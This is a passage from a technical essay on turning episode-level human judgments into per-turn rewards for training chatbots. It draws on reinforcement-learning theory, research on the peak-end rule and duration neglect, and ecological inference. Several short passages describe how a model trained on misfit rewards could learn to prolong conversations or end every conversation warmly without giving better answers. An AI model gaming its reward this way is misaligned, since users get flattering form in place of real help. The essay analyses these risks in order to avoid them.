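| 1 | 10 | 0.0045 | 2.0 |

Small, consistent advantages are easier to see in a whole episode because they add up. Once the total gap is large enough to reach the flat part of the sigmoid, the comparison loses most of its information. The table assumes that people are equally consistent when they compare long episodes and single turns. If long episodes are harder to compare, people's choices will be noisier and the sigmoid will flatten at a larger gap.

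### Feedback on segments

A compromise is to cut each episode into segments and ask for one judgment per segment. Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, studied how much this helps an agent that learns by trial and error. Their episodes have H steps in m equal segments, and each step's reward lies between −r_max and r_max. After each segment, the agent receives either binary or sum feedback. Binary feedback is a thumbs up or thumbs down, and the probability of a thumbs up is the sigmoid of the segment's total reward. Sum feedback is that total plus random noise. Du and colleagues measured regret, the reward the agent loses while learning compared with the best policy.

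With binary feedback, the upper bound on their algorithm's regret contains the factor

exp(H × r_max / (2m))

The exponent is half the largest possible segment total, so the bound grows exponentially with segment length. They also prove that no algorithm can avoid a factor of nearly this size. When segment totals are large, almost every segment gets the same thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating whether the agent acts well or slightly less well, so the agent learns very little from each rating.

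With sum feedback, the number of segments hardly matters, since the upper bound depends on it only logarithmically and the lower bound does not depend on it. Shorter segments provide more observations, but each covers fewer steps, and these effects cancel when the aim is to predict an episode's total. The upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of the square root of the number of state-action pairs (combinations of situation and action), so finer feedback could help by up to that factor in problems with many distinct steps.

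Du and colleagues ran simulations with 100-step episodes and a maximum reward of 0.5 per step. At these settings, the exponential factor is about 3.5 with 20 segments and 70 billion with one. Regret under binary feedback grew very rapidly as the number of segments fell from 20 to 1. Regret under sum feedback, tested in a smaller environment, stayed almost the same.

In October 2026, Liu, Wang and colleagues extended the theory to environments with too many states to learn one by one, where the reward is a linear function of known features (*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*). They found the same contrast in simulations of 24-step episodes divided into 1 to 24 segments. More segments reduced regret substantially under binary feedback but made little difference under sum feedback.

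Saturation may not explain all of that reduction. The maximum reward was 0.1 per step, so an episode's total never exceeded 2.4. Even at 2.4, p(1 − p) is 0.076, about a third of its maximum. The algorithm adds random noise to its reward estimates so that the agent explores, and the formula for this noise also depends on segment length.

Liu and colleagues also tried unequal segments. With four or six segments per episode, regret was lowest when they were equal and generally rose as they became more uneven. Jensen's inequality explains why. In the regret bound, a segment of length ℓ adds a cost of

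exp(ℓ × r_max) + 2 + exp(−ℓ × r_max)

which is a convex function of ℓ. If r_max is 1, two segments of 5 steps cost 301 in total, while segments of 2 and 8 steps cost 2,992. Liu and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm could gain from choosing the cuts by content, for example where a conversation changes topic.

### The dispute over step-by-step labels

If episode totals lose so little information, labelling every step may be a waste of money. Researchers have debated this mainly for mathematical reasoning, where annotators can check a solution line by line. Labelling each step is called process supervision, and labelling only the result is called outcome supervision. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that a reward model trained with process supervision picked out correct solutions more reliably than one trained only on whether final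 answers were right.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, argued that process supervision has no large statistical advantage. They fit step rewards to totals by least squares, as in return decomposition, then use those rewards to predict the average total that a policy would earn. With high probability, the error of this prediction is at most proportional to

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(number of candidate reward functions) / n)

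where n is the number of episodes and C measures how well the data cover the policy's behaviour. A developer could therefore estimate the missing step rewards and pass them to any algorithm that needs them. The extra cost grows as a power of H, not exponentially.

A learned reward might be too high early in an episode and too low later, yet give the right total because the errors cancel. Jia and colleagues' proof addresses this by assuming that what happens after a given state does not depend on how the agent reached it. If many different beginnings and endings pass through the same state, their errors vary independently, so the total can be accurate in all those episodes only if the error is nearly constant across the beginnings and across the endings.

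The coverage term C is the largest ratio, across all states and actions, between how often the policy takes an action in a state and how often the data contain that pair. Suppose the data choose at random between two actions at each of ten steps, and the policy always takes the better one. Each of the policy's choices appears in half the episodes, so C is 2, but its complete sequence of choices appears in only one episode in 1,024. Earlier analyses of learning from totals often required the data to cover complete sequences, and Jia and colleagues' main advance is removing that requirement.

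The advance is smaller for chatbots. Jia and colleagues note that when a language model writes text, the state includes everything written so far, so covering the last state means covering the whole sequence. Process supervision has the same difficulty, so the theorem gives a weak guarantee for both and little indication of which is better in practice.

In June 2026, Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculated the cost of totals more exactly. They assume step rewards between 0 and 1 and allow any label between 0 and H that equals the true total on average. To come within ε of the best policy's total, their algorithm needs a number of episodes proportional to

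H⁴ × C / ε²

up to logarithms. They prove that no algorithm can improve on the fourth power of H in general. For process supervision, the corresponding lower bound is H³/ε², so totals cost one extra factor of H.

This result does not contradict the near-equivalence, which allowed for extra powers of H. On Ren and Xie's scale, the earlier guarantee works out at H⁵, so the new result tightens it. The assumptions do differ in other ways:

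| Work | What the episode label is | Main assumptions | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightman and colleagues | Whether the final answer is right | None of a formal kind; an experiment on maths solutions | Step labels gave a better reward model |
| Jia and colleagues | The exact sum, scaled to lie between 0 and 1 | The true reward is among the candidates; the data cover each action in each state | Totals are nearly as good, up to powers of H |
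| Du and colleagues | The sum, with independent noise from each step | A limited set of states; the agent collects its own data | The number of segments hardly matters |
| Ren and Xie | Any bounded label with the right average | As for Jia and colleagues, plus a sufficiently flexible model of future reward | Totals cost one extra factor of H |

Much of the difference between the theoretical results comes from the noise in the label. Ren and Xie's hardest case is a fixed sequence of H steps with two possible actions at each. For such a sequence, a rough calculation gives

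episodes needed ≈ H² × v / ε²

where v is the variance of the random error in a label. With a separate label for each step, v doesn't grow with H, so the cost grows as H². If the label is a sum with independent noise from each step, v grows in proportion to H and the cost as H³. A label that is always either 0 or H can have a variance of H²/4, and this produces the H⁴ in Ren and Xie's theorem. On this particular sequence, then, step labels save two factors of H. (The H³ bound for process supervision is a worst case over a wider set of problems.) Du and colleagues assume the quieter kind of sum, and the room between their two bounds is large enough to contain the remaining factor.

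Human scores are probably closer to the case that needs more data. Someone who rates a conversation from 1 to 5 may be off by half a point whether it has 5 turns or 50. If the same scale covers ten times as many turns, that half point corresponds to ten times as much turn reward.

Lightman and colleagues' experiment does not conflict with the theorems either, because the correctness of a final answer is not a sum of step rewards. One bad step can make the answer wrong, and a faulty argument sometimes reaches the right answer. The theorems also describe what a well-chosen method could learn from enough data, while the experiment compared particular reward models. Jia and colleagues suggest that any practical advantage of process supervision probably comes from the limits of current algorithms.

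The near-equivalence is also much weaker for comparisons than for sums. When each label is a Bradley-Terry choice between two episodes, Jia and colleagues' error bound gains a factor of

V × exp(2V)

where V is the largest possible total. For V = 10 this is nearly 5 billion. They regard the exponential as a basic property of the Bradley-Terry model, not a weakness of their proof. Ren and Xie state that comparisons preserve their main rate, but only up to constants that describe the comparison model over the whole range from 0 to H. The slope of a fixed sigmoid at a gap of H shrinks exponentially as H grows, so those constants can conceal a very large cost.

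### Step rewards from repeated endings

A developer who can restart an episode partway through can get step rewards without asking anyone to label steps. The developer lets a policy finish the episode many times from the same point and averages the final scores. Jia and colleagues prove that this works if each step's reward is its advantage, meaning the change it makes to the expected final score. Using the expected final score itself as the reward can lead to the wrong policy.

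In a small example, an assistant chooses between two opening replies, A and B, and then between two follow-ups. After A, one follow-up leads to a final score of 10 and the other to 0. After B, both lead to 9. The policy that finishes the episodes chooses at random, so the expected score is 5 after A, 9 after B and 7 at the start.

| Plan | True final score | Sum of expected scores | Sum of advantages |
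|---|---|---|---|
| Opening A, then the better follow-up | 10 | 5 + 10 = 15 | −2 + 5 = 3 |
| Opening B, then either follow-up | 9 | 9 + 9 = 18 | 2 + 0 = 2 |

Adding up expected scores favours B because it counts the same future reward twice. The advantages add up to the final score minus the expected score at the start. That starting score is 7 for both plans, so A ranks first when the advantages are summed. If software can check the final answer, a developer can easily rerun the endings. For conversations, people or simulated users would have to continue from the same turn many times, and someone would have to score every ending.

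## When people do not judge an episode by adding up its moments

Return decomposition splits an episode's score into a reward for each turn, and it assumes that people score an episode by adding up the value of its turns. If people give some moments more weight than others, the learned turn rewards can be badly wrong even when their sum matches the score of every episode.

### Judgments that weight moments unequally

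Suppose a person judges an episode of T moments by a weighted average. Moment t has reward r_t and weight w_t, and the weights add up to 1. Then

judgment = mean reward + T × Cov(w, r)

where Cov(w, r) is the covariance between weight and reward over the T moments. This follows from the rule for the average of a product. The average of w_t × r_t is the judgment divided by T, and it also equals the mean weight (1/T) times the mean reward, plus the covariance. Multiplying both by T gives the formula. The judgment is therefore above the mean when the heavily weighted moments are better than the rest, and below it when they are worse.

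A user might rate the turns of one conversation 5, 5, 5, 1 and those of another 3, 4, 4, 5. Both average 4. If the user's overall judgment depends half on this average and half on the last turn, each of the first three turns has a weight of 1/8 and the last has a weight of 5/8. The overall judgment is then 2.5 for the first conversation and 4.5 for the second. The covariance terms, −1.5 and +0.5, account for the differences from the average.

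A developer who assumes equal weights will look for turn scores whose average matches the overall judgment. If the model's input shows which turn comes last, the model can fit all such conversations perfectly by halving the scores of the earlier turns and multiplying the last turn's score by 2.5:

| Turn ratings | Mean rating | Overall judgment | Learned turn scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 |
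| 3, 4, 4, 5 | 4 | 4.5 | 1.5, 2, 2, 12.5 |

In the first conversation, the terrible last turn gets the same score as the three excellent ones.

The model's input often contains only the text up to the turn it is scoring, so it doesn't show whether the conversation ends there. The extra weight then goes to the kinds of turn that tend to come last. Suppose ordinary turns are worth 3 and a warm sign-off is worth 4. If the sign-off always comes last, the model scores it 2.5 points above an ordinary turn, although the true difference is 1. A clarifying question that is also worth 4 but never comes last scores only 0.5 points above an ordinary turn. Reinforcement learning would then favour sign-offs over equally valuable questions.

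If a kind of turn is equally likely to appear in every position, these errors cancel and the model learns the right advantage. Unequal weights then make the judgments noisier but do not bias the learned rewards.

### Peaks, endings and duration

Psychologists have studied how people weight moments mainly through short emotional or painful experiences. According to the peak-end rule, people judge an episode roughly by the average of how it felt at its most intense moment and at its end. A related finding, duration neglect, is that the episode's length has little effect of its own on that judgment.

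The turns in the electricity conversation are worth 2, 2, −3, 2 and 1, so its mean reward is 0.8. The peak-end rule averages only the most intense turn, −3, and the last turn, 1, which gives −1. Under that rule, the user would judge the conversation bad even though the assistant corrected the wrong deadline and drafted the letter.

In *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) showed 32 students short film clips without plots. Six were pleasant, such as penguins diving off a glacier, and six were unpleasant, such as a medical film of an amputation. Each clip had a long version and a version about a third as long, and each student saw one of the two. The students moved a slider to show how they felt from second to second, then rated the whole clip when it ended.

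The sum of the peak and final feelings predicted the overall ratings well, with an average correlation of 0.78 for pleasant clips and 0.69 for unpleasant ones. The correlations with length were 0.13 and 0.25, and they fell to almost zero after the researchers controlled for peak and end. Longer versions of two pleasant clips got lower ratings, although the students' average feelings stayed positive for all or nearly all of the extra time, which is hard to explain if the students were adding up moments.

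The experiment is weaker evidence that peaks and endings matter more than other moments. Fredrickson and Kahneman chose clips with a steady emotional effect, so the peak, end and average feelings were similar. They report that analysing the average added no new information.

In an earlier study described in the same paper, people judged someone else's discomfort from ratings taken every five minutes. They considered the series 2, 5, 8, 4 less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8, although it adds five more minutes of discomfort. The longer series has a higher total (19 versus 15) but a lower average of its peak and final ratings (6 versus 8).

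Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, tested whether people would make the same choice about their own pain. Thirty-two men held one hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they held the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the water warmed to about 15°C, which most found less painful but still unpleasant. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, 22 chose the longer one. Of the 21 men whose discomfort had clearly fallen at the end, 17 chose it. The other 11 split almost evenly.

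A sum-based reward model fitted to these choices would, strangely, assign a positive reward to an extra half-minute in cold water. The first 60 seconds are the same in both trials and cancel in the comparison, so the extra half-minute needs a reward of log(22/10), or +0.79, to account for the 22-to-10 vote.

Duration neglect causes a different error when conversations vary in length. Suppose every turn is worth 4, and users give five-turn and ten-turn conversations the same overall score of 4. If the two lengths are equally common, the best-fitting constant reward per turn is 0.48, which predicts totals of 2.4 and 4.8. Training on this reward would encourage the language model to prolong conversations, even though users rate both lengths the same.

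### How far the peak-end rule holds

Later evidence supports duration neglect more clearly than the special importance of peaks and endings. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined 174 effect sizes from earlier research. The peak-end measure correlated with people's overall evaluations at 0.58, about as strongly as the plain average of all moments did. Duration had essentially no effect.

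Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, randomly assigned 682 patients to a normal colonoscopy or one in which the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. This made the final minutes less painful (1.7 instead of 2.5 on a ten-point scale), which lowered patients' ratings of their total discomfort from 4.9 to 4.4. But average pain correlated more strongly with the overall rating (0.56) than peak pain (0.44) or final pain (0.33) did. A weighted average that includes every moment, with some extra weight on the end, seems to describe these patients better than the strict peak-end rule.

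*Mental effort and discomfort* reports a similar pattern for a demanding mental task. The average, the peak and the end each helped predict how much effort and discomfort people remembered, but the total did not.

The rule may be weaker still for everyday experiences. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* cites research on ordinary days in three national samples, which found that the time-weighted average of people's feelings best predicted how they evaluated the day and that endings had little influence. The same paper cites evidence that the effects of peak and end fade between three and seven weeks after an experience. Annotators usually rate a chatbot conversation straight away, when those effects should be strongest, but most such conversations are more like an ordinary day than a colonoscopy.

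An experiment on conversation suggests that endings matter because of what they mean to people. In the 1991 experiment, which Fredrickson ran and later described with Kahneman, people talked with a new acquaintance in three half-hour sessions. Some believed that the acquaintance would end that day, while others expected to meet again. Participants watched recordings to rate how they had felt during the conversations, and they also evaluated the relationship as a whole. Feelings during the final conversation closely matched the overall evaluation among people who thought the acquaintance was over, but not among those who expected to meet again. If chatbot users behave similarly, the last turn may count for more in a one-off request than in a conversation they plan to resume.

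### Judging decisions by where they lead

Reward models for robots and games often learn from people's choices between short segments of behaviour. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people judge a segment by the situation it leads to as well as by the rewards within it. In one of their examples, a car speeds towards a brick wall in the first segment, and a car escapes a crash with only a scrape in the second. The first has the higher total reward if it stops before the impact, but most people would probably prefer the second.

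They propose that people compare segments by regret, which measures how far a segment falls short of the best possible decisions. When the effects of actions are certain,

regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards in the segment + V(end))

where V is the most reward the agent could still earn from a given situation. For example, suppose each step costs 1 and the agent starts five steps from its goal, so V(start) is −5. Two steps towards the goal leave it three steps away, and the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. Two steps in the opposite direction leave it seven steps away, and the regret is 4. Both segments have a total reward of −2, so a sum-based model predicts an even split. The regret model predicts that people will prefer the first 98% of the time.

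When chance affects the outcome, Knox and colleagues judge each action by its expected result, so buying a lottery ticket can be a bad decision even if the ticket wins.

Researchers tested the idea on people with a game in which a delivery van moves around a grid. Reaching the destination earns 50 points, hitting a sheep loses 50, and most moves lose a small amount. Participants learned the rules and payoffs, then compared pairs of short segments and chose the one they preferred. Excluding people who had misunderstood the game left 1,812 choices from 50 participants. Among pairs with the same difference in total reward, people tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's situation more (correlation about 0.3).

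The average test loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the sum-based model and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50% for the choice a person made. The regret model described people's choices better, but it left much of their behaviour unexplained. Reward functions learned with the regret model also led to near-optimal driving more often when trained on 18 to 91 choices. With at least 181 choices, reward functions from both models always did.

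If people choose by regret but a developer fits a reward model that assumes they choose by summed reward, the learned step scores are the advantages from the previous section, apart from a constant. In the example, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has −2, although each has a true reward of −1. These scores are useful for choosing the next step, but they are inaccurate as estimates of each step's true reward.

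Even if people do add up rewards, adding a constant to every step's reward does not change the predicted choices between segments of equal length, just as it does not for single responses. But adding 2 per step in the example would turn a penalty of 1 into a reward of 1, and the best policy would then avoid the goal for as long as possible. Similarly, comparisons between conversations of equal length cannot show whether users would welcome another turn or find it a burden. Knox and colleagues prove that an unlimited number of choices based on regret would identify the best policies, because any change to the rewards that affects which actions are best also changes the regrets.

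The regret model assumes that people can recognise a good decision. The researchers made their game hard enough that participants often struggled to do so, and the regret model still did better than one that sums the payoffs. But the participants knew the payoffs, whereas someone who asks a chatbot for legal advice may not know whether its third answer brought them closer to winning their case.

### Learning the combination from data

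A developer can also avoid choosing a rule in advance. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, borrow a method from multiple instance learning, where training examples come in labelled bags of unlabelled items. They treat an episode as a bag, its moments as the items in order, and its total score as the label.

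The episode score is still a sum, but each moment's reward can depend on what happened earlier:

episode score = sum of R(moment t, h_t)

Here h_t is a hidden state, a short list of numbers that a neural network updates after every moment. It could represent a fact about the episode, such as whether a task is complete, or about the person, such as their mood.

In one of the test tasks used by Early and colleagues, an agent earns a reward in a treasure zone only if it has already collected a key elsewhere. The basic input shows only the agent's position, so a model that scores each moment separately cannot detect whether the agent has the key. A network with a hidden state can learn to track this from the total scores. Early and colleagues report that their models recovered the rewards accurately across five tasks, and that agents trained on these models sometimes did better than agents that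 received the true rewards and hidden states.

All the scores came from formulas, so the experiments show that a network can learn a rule for combining moments, but not which rule people use. A language model that reads the whole conversation before each turn already has the information it would need to learn such a rule.

This flexibility makes it harder to interpret the turn rewards. Early and colleagues tested one method that estimates the judgment after each turn and treats the change as that turn's reward. For the conversation with ratings of 5, 5, 5 and 1, the running judgments under the earlier rule are 5, 5, 5 and 2.5, so the turn rewards are 5, 0, 0 and −2.5. These add up to the correct overall judgment, but the second and third turns get a reward of 0 even though the user would rate both 5. Early and colleagues found that this method often predicted rewards poorly and that learning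 the rewards directly worked better.

### Turn ratings and conversation ratings

To find out how chatbot users combine their judgments of single turns into an overall judgment, a researcher needs the same people to rate both the turns and the whole conversation. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) has turn ratings but lacks overall ratings. It used 1,833 Chinese-language conversations in which 115 people planned recipes, gifts, trips or ways to learn a skill. The participants rated 8,060 assistant turns from 1 to 5. The questions about the whole conversation covered memory, detail, availability and diversity, but not overall satisfaction.

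These data therefore cannot show how well turn ratings predict an overall rating, but they do show how much an average could hide. The mean turn rating was 4.23, and 16% of turns scored 3 or less. Conversations averaged 4.4 rated turns, so one bad turn would often be among several good ones. The researchers suggest that a few key turns may dominate a user's experience, but their data do not test this.

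The participants also rated the turns after the conversation had ended, so a disappointing final answer could have lowered their ratings of earlier turns. This means even the turn ratings are not a pure record of how each moment felt at the time.

Replacing users with an AI judge would not solve the problem yet. In the benchmark's tests, which all used the small language model Qwen3-8B, the best judge without information about the user correlated at only 0.21 with human turn ratings. Giving the judge a summary of how the same user had rated other conversations, and adjusting its scores to that user's habits, raised the correlation to 0.36. In a smaller test, the stronger GPT-5.4-mini reached 0.42 with the same summary and adjustment. Developers depend on this kind of judgment when they ask a language model to divide a conversation's score among its turns.

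### The case for judging the whole

The overall judgment may be right even when it differs from the sum of the moments, because some value exists only in the whole. Suppose a list of ingredients and a cooking method are worth nothing separately but 4 together. If conversations are equally likely to contain both, only the list, only the method, or neither, the best-fitting sum gives each part 1.33. Half a recipe then scores 1.33 instead of 0, and a complete one scores 2.67 instead of 4.

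Endings can also deserve extra weight. If the last turn of the 5, 5, 5, 1 conversation was a letter the user had to send, three excellent explanations may not make up for a useless letter. In that case, 2.5 is a fairer judgment than 4. Someone who wants to settle a bill also has no reason to value a longer conversation. Fredrickson (2000) suggested that moments with strong personal meaning dominate people's evaluations, so unequal weights would reflect what people care about. Her experiment with new acquaintances fits this view, because the final conversation mattered only to people who believed it was the last.

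The cold-water study is the best counterexample. On average, the men said the longer trial caused less discomfort overall, although it consisted of the entire shorter trial followed by extra time in slowly warming water. Kahneman and colleagues doubt that anyone would have kept a hand in that water if offered a dry towel after 60 seconds. They found no valid reason for the preference and called it a mistake. The men generally knew which trial was longer but did not use that knowledge when they chose.

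The two cases differ in whether the person has a reason for giving some moments more weight than others. The letter matters more than the explanations because the user needs it, but nothing about the last half-minute in cold water made the additional pain worthwhile. When there is such a reason, the developer should keep the overall judgment of the episode as the target and stop assuming that it is the sum of its moments. Otherwise, ratings of single moments are the better guide.

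Even a sound overall judgment applies only to the episode as a whole, and optimising it can be risky. The longer colonoscopies left patients with better memories of the procedure but did not reduce their worst pain, which averaged about 8 out of 10 in both groups. Better memories may still be worthwhile in medicine if they make patients more willing to return for screening, but the evidence for this was modest. After the longer procedure 53% returned, compared with 48% after the normal one, and the difference was statistically significant only after adjustment for patients' medical histories. A chatbot trained on overall scores could likewise learn to end every conversation warmly without giving better answers.

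## What group totals can reveal about individuals

A developer may know only the totals for a batch of labels, such as the share that favoured the shorter response and the share that came from programmers. Political scientists face the same problem when they have election results and census figures for each district but no record of how individuals voted. Ecological inference offers methods for using such totals to estimate how members of each group chose.

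### The ecological fallacy

In 1950 the sociologist W. S. Robinson used the 1930 US census to compare correlations among individuals with correlations among states. People born abroad were slightly more likely to be illiterate (a correlation of 0.12), but across the 48 states, those with more immigrants tended to have less illiteracy (−0.53). This was because immigrants had tended to settle in states where the native-born population was unusually literate. Assuming that a pattern among groups also holds among individuals is called the ecological fallacy.

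*The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (Kuriwaki and McCartan, 2026) gives an example from the 1968 presidential election, in which George Wallace ran as a segregationist. In North Carolina, Wallace did best in counties with many Black residents, even though only 0.3% of Black voters in the former Confederate states said in a survey that they had voted for him. White voters in those counties supported him more than White voters elsewhere did. In neighbouring South Carolina, the pattern among counties was the reverse.

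Annotation data could mislead in the same way. If batches with more programmers favour shorter responses, the reason may be that programmers prefer them, or that the company sends programmers the coding prompts, for which everyone prefers short responses.

### Bounds that need no assumptions

The total for a batch is an average of the groups' rates, weighted by composition. With two groups,

total = (programmers' share × programmers' rate) + (writers' share × writers' rate)

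where a group's rate is the share of its labels that favour the shorter response. This accounting identity holds exactly for the labels in the batch. It is one equation with two unknown rates.

Suppose programmers supply 60% of the labels, writers supply 40%, and 70% of all the labels favour the shorter response. Duncan and Davis pointed out in 1953 that such totals limit the possible rates within each group, which here are the shares of each group's labels that favour the shorter response. Even if every writer's label favoured it, the writers would account for only 40 of the 70 percentage points. The programmers must supply at least the other 30, so their rate is at least 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, and it could be as high as 1. By the same reasoning, the writers' rate is between 0.25 and 1.

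The higher one group's rate is, the lower the other's must be. If the programmers' rate is 0.5, the writers' is 1, and if the programmers' is 1, the writers' is 0.25. The totals therefore don't show which group likes short responses more. McCartan and Kuriwaki (2026) note in *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* that the bounds for different groups almost always overlap in practice.

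Bounds are most useful when one group dominates. If programmers supplied 95% of the batch and the total were 70%, their rate would be between 68% and 74%, but the writers' rate could be anything from 0% to 100%.

### Goodman's regression

Batches with different compositions provide more equations. In 1953, the statistician Leo Goodman described the standard method, which is to fit a straight line to the totals as one group's share varies, then read the line's values at 0% and 100%. Suppose programmers supply 20% of one batch and 70% of another, and the totals are 0.40 and 0.65. The total rises by 0.25 when the programmers' share rises by 50 percentage points. Extending the line gives a rate of 0.8 for a batch with only programmers and 0.3 for one with only writers.

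The method assumes that a group's rate doesn't change systematically with the batch's composition. Suppose the programmers' rate is 0.8 in both batches, but the writers' rate rises from 0.3 in the first to 0.5 in the second. The second total is then 0.71, and the line gives 0.90 for programmers and 0.28 for writers. Both estimates are wrong, but the developer couldn't tell from the totals. If the writers' rate rose to 0.9 instead, the estimate for programmers would be 1.09, which is impossible. Kuriwaki and McCartan point out that chance variation can produce an impossible estimate even when the assumption holds.

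A different assumption fits the original totals equally well. In the neighbourhood model, which David Freedman and colleagues proposed in 1991, all groups in a batch behave alike and only the batches differ. Both groups then have a rate of 0.40 in the first batch and 0.65 in the second. If the batches are the same size, the overall rates are 0.59 for programmers and 0.47 for writers, instead of 0.8 and 0.3. To choose between these answers, the developer needs to know how the company assembled the batches.

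### King's model and its critics

In 1997 the political scientist Gary King combined Goodman's regression with the Duncan–Davis bounds. In his model, each batch has its own pair of rates, drawn from a two-dimensional bell curve cut off at 0 and 1. A batch's total restricts its pair to a line, and the model uses the other batches to estimate which points on that line are most likely.

The batch with 60% programmers has a total of 0.70. If the other batches suggest average rates of 0.8 for programmers and 0.3 for writers, the predicted total is 0.60, which is 0.10 too low. If the two rates vary independently and by the same amount, the best estimates for this batch are about 0.92 for programmers and 0.38 for writers (ignoring the cut-off). Before rounding, these estimates reproduce the total exactly. The programmers' estimate moves further from its average because they supplied more of the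 labels.

Critics objected that King claimed too much by titling his book *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem*. Kuriwaki and McCartan show that his basic model relies on the same assumption as Goodman's, since it draws each area's rates independently of the area's composition. Truncating the distribution keeps the estimates within the possible range but doesn't remove the bias.

One test of methods for inferring individual behavior from group totals used North Carolina, where public records list each voter's race and party. The records showed that 19.5% of White voters and 73.8% of Black voters were registered Democrats, a gap of 54 percentage points. King's model estimated a gap of 72 points. Black voters are more Democratic in heavily Black precincts than elsewhere, and those precincts strongly influence the fitted line. A newer method that also used income, education, age and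 distance to a city reduced the error by 6 points but still overestimated the gap.

King's model can also understate uncertainty. McCartan and Kuriwaki simulated data from a version of the model in which three background variables affected both the rates and the composition. The model's 95% intervals contained the true value 22% of the time without those variables and 74% of the time with them.

King later helped to develop a more cautious approach. In 2020, Wenxin Jiang, King and colleagues let each group's rate change in a straight line with composition. If x is the programmers' share, their rate is a + a′x and the writers' rate is b + b′x, so

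total = b + (a − b + b′)x + (a′ − b′)x²

Fitting this curve gives three coefficients, but there are four unknowns. The fourth is limited by the requirement that every rate stay between 0 and 1, which gives a range for each group. The team tested the method on 8,430 datasets with known answers. In the 88% that met the method's conditions, the ranges were on average 44% narrower than the Duncan–Davis bounds and still contained the true value about 99% of the time.

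### Two conditions for a reliable estimate

Regression on totals gives the right group rates under two conditions. One is that, among batches with the same background characteristics, a group's average rate is unrelated to the batch's composition and size. Kuriwaki and McCartan call this coarsening at random, and compare it to the assumption that lets researchers estimate a drug's effect from patients who chose their own treatment. For annotators, the background might be the type of prompt, so if programmers get most of the coding prompts, the developer should compare coding batches with each other.

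The accounting identity makes this adjustment simpler than in most regressions. Among batches with the same background, the expected total changes linearly with composition, so the developer can fit a separate line for each background. Each line gives an estimate of the group's rate at the point where the group supplies every label in the batch. The group's overall rate is the average of these estimates, weighted by how many labels the group supplied in each background.

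Good background data can make these estimates much more accurate. McCartan and Kuriwaki estimated Republican registration in the Miami area, where Hispanic voters of Cuban origin are more Republican than other Hispanic voters. Without background data, a regression overestimated Republican registration among Hispanic voters by 9 percentage points and gave negative estimates for Black and Asian voters. Adjusting for Cuban origin, income, past election results and other variables reduced the error for Hispanic voters to 0.4 points.

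Group composition must also vary enough, even among batches with the same background. Estimates of how men and women vote based on district totals are unstable because most districts have nearly equal numbers of each. Adjusting for background can make this worse by removing the variation that remains. If programmers judge all the coding prompts and writers judge all the others, batches of the same prompt type all have the same composition, so regression cannot separate the effects of the groups from those of the prompts.

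A developer can randomly assign prompts and annotators to batches with deliberately different compositions, whereas political scientists cannot move voters between districts. This design satisfies both conditions if annotators work separately. However, a developer with that much control could usually record each annotator's group as well, so the design is mainly useful where privacy rules forbid doing so.

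If the assignment was not random, a hidden factor may still bias the result. McCartan and Kuriwaki adapted a formula that limits how large this bias can be:

size of bias ≤ ρ × S × C₁ × C₂

S is a scale that the developer can estimate from the data. C₁² is the share of the remaining variation in the totals that the hidden factor would explain. C₂ measures, very roughly, how much of the remaining variation in composition the hidden factor would explain. The correlation ρ is at most 1, and setting it to 1 gives the worst case.

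They applied the formula to air pollution in 31,853 US postal areas. They estimated that, among people with household incomes under $20,000, non-White residents were exposed to 2 micrograms per cubic metre more fine-particle pollution than White residents. A hidden factor that scored below about 3% on both measures could not explain the whole difference. To judge whether a stronger factor was plausible, they left out known variables one at a time. A hidden factor as strong as education or population density would probably not change the sign of the difference, but one as strong as geographic location easily could.

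A curved relationship between composition and the totals would mean that the first condition fails, but a straight line doesn't prove that it holds. If both groups' rates change with composition by the same amount, the squared term in the formula with x² disappears, and the regression is biased without any visible curve.

### From a group's rate to its reward gap

A correct group rate is an average over the people in the group. If programmers choose the shorter response 80% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model gives them a reward gap of log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. But half of them might choose it 99% of the time and the other half 61%. Their reward gaps would then be 4.60 and 0.45, with a mean of 2.52 rather than 1.39, so the Jensen gap of the sigmoid remains within the group.

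Group rates remove the part of the error that comes from differences between groups. If equal numbers of programmers and writers have rates of 0.8 and 0.3, pooling gives a share of 0.55 and a gap of 0.20. Converting each group's rate to a gap before averaging gives 0.27. Averaged ratings don't need this conversion if the developer wants the mean rating.

### Episodes as mixes of moments

The accounting identity also applies to an episode whose score is the sum of the rewards for its turns. Kinds of turn replace annotator groups, and the score is the number of turns of each kind times their average reward, summed over all kinds. The earlier example, which compared two episodes to separate helpful turns from filler, was therefore a Goodman regression and needs the same two conditions.

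Regressing episode totals on the number of turns of each kind recovers the reward for each kind only if that reward doesn't depend on the mix of turns in the episode. Suppose an answer is always worth 2, while a clarifying question is worth 1 if it is the only one and 0 if there are three. A conversation with one question and four answers totals 9, and one with three questions and two answers totals 4. The regression gives 2.3 for answers and −0.2 for questions. A language model trained on these rewards would learn to avoid questions, although no question lowered a total.

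The groups must also vary in composition. In the electricity conversation, the wrong deadline was worth −3 and its correction 2. If every error leads to exactly one correction, the totals show only that the pair is worth −1, not whether the correction helped.

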